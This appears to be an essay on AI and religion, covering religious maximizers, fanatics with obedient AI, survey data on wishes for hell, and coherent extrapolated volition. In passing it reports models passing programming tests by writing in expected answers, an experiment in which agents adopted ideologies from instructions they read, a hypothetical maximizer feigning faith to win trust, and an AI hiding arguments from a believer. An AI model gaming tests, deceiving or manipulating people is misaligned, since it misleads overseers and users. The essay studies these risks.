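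The experiment changed what the agents read but not their trained parameters, so it can't show whether a model would resist retraining. Some of the converts may have been playing a role. Whatever the ideology, the most successful instructions tended to use the same vocabulary of consciousness, resonance and persistence, which overlaps with the language of Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations. If models fall into this style so readily when they talk to one another, their use of it is poor evidence that they believe anything in particular.

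An AI can also overstep in an ordinary, assigned task without having a sacred goal of its own. Some models passed Anthropic's programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The same habit would be more worrying in an agent assigned to win converts.

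## Who might give an AI a religious goal, and whose religion

Many people value salvation above everything else, so they seem far more likely to give an AI a religious goal than the goal of making paperclips.

Most people identify with a religion. In 2022, when the world's population reached eight billion, there were about 2.38 billion Christians, 1.81 billion Muslims, 1.16 billion Hindus and 507 million Buddhists, according to surveys. Together they made up 73% of humanity, and followers of folk religions brought the total to roughly 80%. These figures include people who seldom pray. The share may not fall much this century, because eight of the ten countries that demographers expect to be most populous in 2100 are very religious today.

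Few of these believers could build an advanced AI, though. In a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, which includes many AI safety researchers, 86% of respondents called themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious. AI engineers in general may be more religious. But religious builders would also have to want the AI to pursue their religion above everything else and without limit, which few religious people demand even of themselves.

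People may also get something very different from what they ask for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that an AI written by al-Qaeda programmers would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He considers this no worse than the tiny smiley faces that well-meaning researchers might get from an AI they had trained to make people smile, and he thinks those researchers are far more likely to finish their AI first. In his view, the designers' intentions hardly matter until somebody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal.

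People are much more likely to ask an AI to save souls than to make paperclips, but it doesn't follow that they are much more likely to get an AI that pursues that goal. A failed attempt to give an AI the goal of saving souls might leave it with one that still looks religious, as with the AI with the baptism register, or one as meaningless as making paperclips.

### Machines made for the faithful

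In 2015, the Presbyterian pastor Christopher Benek said in a Gizmodo interview that Christ's redemption extends to "all of creation, even AI", and that people should encourage an autonomous AI to take part in it. One headline said that evangelists planned to convert atheist computers. *Religion in the Time of Superintelligence* (Prisco, 2015) quotes Benek as arguing that AIs more intelligent than people should also understand morality better, and might lead people to "new levels of holiness".

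Benek assumes what the orthogonality thesis denies. A paperclip maximizer might accept his invitation, but only to win a congregation's trust. Prisco would let AIs study every religion and choose for themselves. He doubts that a superhuman AI would accept the "petty, provincial aspects" of traditional religions, and expects it to develop its own cosmology. Neither man proposes a maximizer, and both would let the AI decide about faith.

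McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, expects religious parents who buy a robot nanny to want it to teach their own morality, for example by telling a child not to eat pork or swear. He predicts that manufacturers will therefore hire imams, rabbis, priests and monks to approve the software, and will sell Shi'ite and Sunni models, or Orthodox, Conservative and Reform ones. He thinks the robots will probably also try to convert people and other robots. To guarantee a robot's loyalty, a community might one day copy a revered member's memory of a religious experience into thousands of machines.

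Most of this is speculation, and the one existing religious robot McBride describes is much simpler. In 2014, the Associated Press reported that an Iranian teacher had adapted a South Korean robot kit to show children how to pray. The robot, called Veldan, can prostrate itself, but it has no goal of getting more children to pray.

McBride's nanny would be fairly harmless too if its religion consisted of rules for one household. The danger would come from combining its missionary work with its guaranteed loyalty. A manufacturer that only wanted to please its customers would build much of a religious maximizer if it rewarded its robots for each convert and made sure that nobody could later change the robots' minds.

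A religion could use AI to recruit members, enforce doctrine, watch for apostates and undermine its rivals. If its leaders thought that another faith was about to do the same, they might cut corners on safety to keep up, much as governments might in an arms race. Religions with official status could also draw on a state's money. The worry about such a race applies mainly to faiths that compete for converts, since many Hindus and Buddhists don't claim that theirs is the only true religion. Where faiths do make that claim, some people expect the race to be as dangerous as one between countries, because countries can gain from trading with each other.

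### Feedback from the afterlife

AI developers rely on people's reactions to find out whether a system is giving people what they want. Someone who receives the wrong pizza can complain. But a devout Christian or Muslim who wants above all to reach heaven can't report whether the AI's help worked, and neither can a Hindu who hopes for a better rebirth. A Buddhist may want to free herself from strong wants altogether, so an AI that learned her preferences and satisfied them might be working against her.

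McBride's clerical advisers could give the AI feedback, but this would only show what they approved of. Suppose a Sunni panel and a Shi'ite panel rate the same thousand answers and disagree about a hundred. The AI can't observe which panel is right about salvation. If its developers train it on one panel's ratings, it will learn that panel's theology along with any mistakes.

Some people who think about alignment have the opposite worry, that an AI might serve religious values too faithfully. If it noticed that a woman valued her faith, it might hide arguments against that faith from her and steer her away from people who had left it. She would be satisfied with the AI and never learn what she had missed. If billions of people used such an AI, it could lock them into their present beliefs.

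One suggested remedy is for the AI to teach people to reason well, so that they give up false beliefs on their own. This requires a much better account of good reasoning than philosophers have. Many believers would also want the account to include revelation and tradition, and they could see an AI that taught everyone a secular version as promoting atheism.

### Zealots with an obedient AI

An AI could also serve a religious tyrant without having a religious goal itself. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues describe fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. (This is different from fanaticism in decision theory.) They argue that such people were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One of these was the Taiping Rebellion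 in China, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war that killed more than twenty million people.

Of the three traits, a religious maximizer needs only the willingness to use any means. It can doubt that heaven exists and hate nobody. An obedient AI may have none of the traits and still carry out a fanatic's orders, so better alignment techniques could make fanatics more dangerous. Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers, who lack such techniques, end up with a solar system full of tiny books, but better techniques could get them the society they want. Althaus and colleagues suggest that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse obedient AIs rather than from disobedient AIs.

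A fanatic might, for example, order an AI to build hell. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants agreed that if there were no hell, humanity should build one where the wicked would suffer terribly for eternity, answered "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

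If the participants were split evenly among these six countries, each percentage would come from only about 180 people and could easily be off by five points. Endorsing hell in a questionnaire also has no consequences for the respondent. Still, the results suggest that more than a tiny fringe hold this wish. They include people who aren't religious, since most people in China don't take part in organised religion. An earlier piece, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, points out that fanatics may regard everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer, in which case most of humanity would, in their view, deserve punishment.

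Some readers thought that this focus on fanatics was too narrow. In the comments on *long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociology student from Indonesia pointed to the country's anti-communist killings of 1965–66. Between 500,000 and a million people died, and Western governments that saw themselves as defenders of freedom encouraged the killers. A co-author of the post replied that fanatical anti-communism had caused the killings and that they violated liberal principles. Another commenter warned liberals against excusing their own side's crimes in this way while blaming communist crimes on communism.

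The student's objection matters for AI because an owner who is sure of their own benevolence may not look like a zealot to anyone. Keeping powerful AI away from known extremists would not stop such a person. Althaus and colleagues also recommend preventing anyone from using AI to stage a coup, which would protect people from both known extremists and owners like this.

### Three instructions

A religious community with an obedient AI could tell it to follow a scripture, to do what believers now want, or to do what they would want if they were better informed. These instructions could have very different results if the scripture prescribes death for working on the Sabbath.

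| Instruction | What the AI does about the Sabbath law |
|---|---|
| Follow this scripture | It enforces the death penalty |
| Do what believers now want | It spares people if most believers oppose the penalty, but may enforce it if they support it |
| Do what they would want if better informed | It predicts what they would conclude after learning more and thinking longer |

Yudkowsky explains why a list of commandments can't replace human judgement. For the sake of argument, he treats human values as a sum of many parts:

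U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is an outcome, and each part scores it by something people care about. Ten commandments might give the AI slightly wrong copies of the first ten parts, and it would ignore the other 235. It might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. A human student fills such gaps without noticing because she shares her teacher's emotions. The AI doesn't share them, so even a sincere reading of the text could lead to disaster.

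Doing what people now want fails for a different reason, which is that people can be wrong about how to reach their goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this and hand him box A, you have followed his request without helping him. Similarly, a mother who wants above all for her sick son to recover might ask the AI to keep doctors away because she believes that prayer alone will cure him.

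Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. He thinks a powerful AI needs different rules, since one badly chosen wish could destroy everything.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is the most developed version of the third instruction. The AI would predict what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that people had in common. Bostrom tentatively supports the idea.

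The prediction becomes less reliable the further it moves from people's present views. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need strong agreement before it steers humanity towards a particular future, and much less before it prevents something. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If each member of the smaller group cared ten times as much, their total would be 100 against 60. A religious minority could therefore block a plan to suppress its worship even if most people mildly favoured the plan.

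Fred also has a religion, and Yudkowsky uses it to show that a moral ideal might survive the process even if the religious belief connected with it doesn't. Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, though he claims that Steve is a danger to others. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. The AI predicts that Fred will learn that such beings are a myth, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger anyway. It therefore doesn't count the murder among the things he wants.

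CEV could also lead the AI to follow a religion. Yudkowsky says that if the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an imaginary text from horror fiction, were truly the source of all goodness, CEV would already account for this. If a scripture is right, and people would recognise this once they knew more, they would want the AI to follow it.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky then asks what the al-Qaeda programmers should do if they were clever enough to make an AI share their goals. He supposes that they have al-Qaeda's morals but are unusually cautious and worry about accidentally ruining the future of Islam. They imagine an atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence, and ask what advice would stop him from ruining that future.

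One of them suggests telling him to obey the Qur'an. Another replies that he would never agree, and that he might misinterpret the text. They need advice that could correct even a person's deepest mistakes, and that he would give them in return. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on what he would want if he knew more and thought better. Because they wouldn't trust him to get even that right, they would tell him to include all of humanity. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, but they would expect everyone to come to Islam with enough knowledge and reflection.

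Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this kind of agreement to a dispute between two scientists about the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would agree to program an AI with the other's figure or one halfway between. But they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence, because each expects to be right. Such an agreement is much easier to reach before they have seen the answer.

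Supporters of CEV have given similar reasons for including religious extremists. The extremists' welfare matters even if nobody learns anything about morality from them. Excluding them would also make other groups fear being excluded next, and people might start fighting over who should be included. Some supporters also hope the problem would resolve on its own, because people tend to become less religious as they learn more.

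But real fanatics may not behave like Yudkowsky's programmers. By Althaus and colleagues' definition, fanatics are certain they are right, so they have no reason to look for advice that would correct their deepest mistakes. They may try to make their present values permanent and see compromise as betrayal. Some might still want the same things after learning more. The thought experiment gives a cautious believer a good reason to accept CEV, but it probably wouldn't persuade a fanatic.

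### Does the process assume that religion is false?

A believer could object that CEV has a secular answer built in. Some of its supporters expect it to make people less religious, and Yudkowsky seems to think this is possible. He discusses letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted result and stop the AI if it is terrible. If al-Qaeda programmers used such a judge, he would want strong safeguards against meddling, because he doesn't want them "to discover that we'll all end up as atheists".

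The method may also favour the secular side. "Knew more" and "thought faster" describe a better scientist more obviously than a better Christian. If faith is a gift from God, or depends on prayer and humility, then knowing more and thinking faster won't necessarily bring someone closer to it.

CEV's defenders can answer that thinking faster is only part of the process. CEV is also meant to reflect what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, so a woman who wishes she were more faithful would be modeled as more faithful. CEV should also follow her wishes about how to predict what she wants, so if she would reject a method that ignored prayer, the AI should take this into account. Yudkowsky allows that people might not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them at all, in which case the attempt should fail early and harmlessly.

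This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate bias, but the AI could still be wrong about God. In Arbital's version of CEV, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew everything it knew. If it concludes from its evidence that there is no God, it will treat that conclusion as a fact the better-informed believer would know. If the conclusion is wrong, the mistake will affect its predictions of everyone's wishes. A humanist would face the same risk from an AI that wrongly concluded that a religion was true. Neither believers nor humanists should agree to CEV without first asking how the AI forms its beliefs about God.

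The programmers also have to choose the definition that the process starts from. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final results, each of which would look best by its own standards. For example, a definition that began with prayer might never lead to the same result as one that began with science.

### If people still disagree

People might never agree about religion, however much they learned. Arbital recommends that the AI leave such matters alone. If everyone wants to stay alive but people disagree about pizza toppings, it should keep them alive and let them choose their own pizza. It could treat religion the same way, by preventing forced conversions and letting people worship as they liked. This would not seem neutral to someone who thinks that tolerating false worship sends people to hell.

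A person's own values may also conflict. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), Häggström suggests that people want something to strive for, but also want to get it. Each improvement would leave them with less to strive for, until they reached a life of constant pleasure that most of them would find meaningless. If reconciling these wishes means giving up something central, CEV may have no acceptable answer. Häggström notes that a God who wanted to please us would face the same dilemma.

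The wish to create hell causes a more serious problem. One way to settle disagreements would be to let people's predicted selves negotiate, on the understanding that if they fail, a lottery will make one of them dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would create heaven, then for an ordinary person the lottery is worth

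0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would rather let the 1% have all the resources than risk the lottery, if the 1% promised not to build hell. If 11% of people wanted hell, the lowest figure in Althaus and colleagues' survey, the lottery would be worth −10.11. The survey measured what people want now, and many of them might change their minds after learning more. But the lottery would still be worse than nothing if only one person in a hundred continued to want hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to use the lottery.

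Arbital describes a possible safeguard against a cruel majority. Better-informed versions of the project's contributors could veto the result. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people that would seize power without considering others' wishes or welfare. After a second veto, the AI would shut down.

This would remove an ordinary tyrant but might not remove a sincere inquisitor, who tortures heretics because he cares about their souls. The contributors could still veto the second result, but they might approve it if they shared his theology.

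Arbital advises giving the first advanced AI a limited task rather than trying CEV with it, because CEV is too complicated to get right at the first attempt. For example, the community with the Sabbath law could ask the first AI to translate its scripture, while the community's members continue to decide which laws to enforce. People could agree in advance to try CEV with a later AI.
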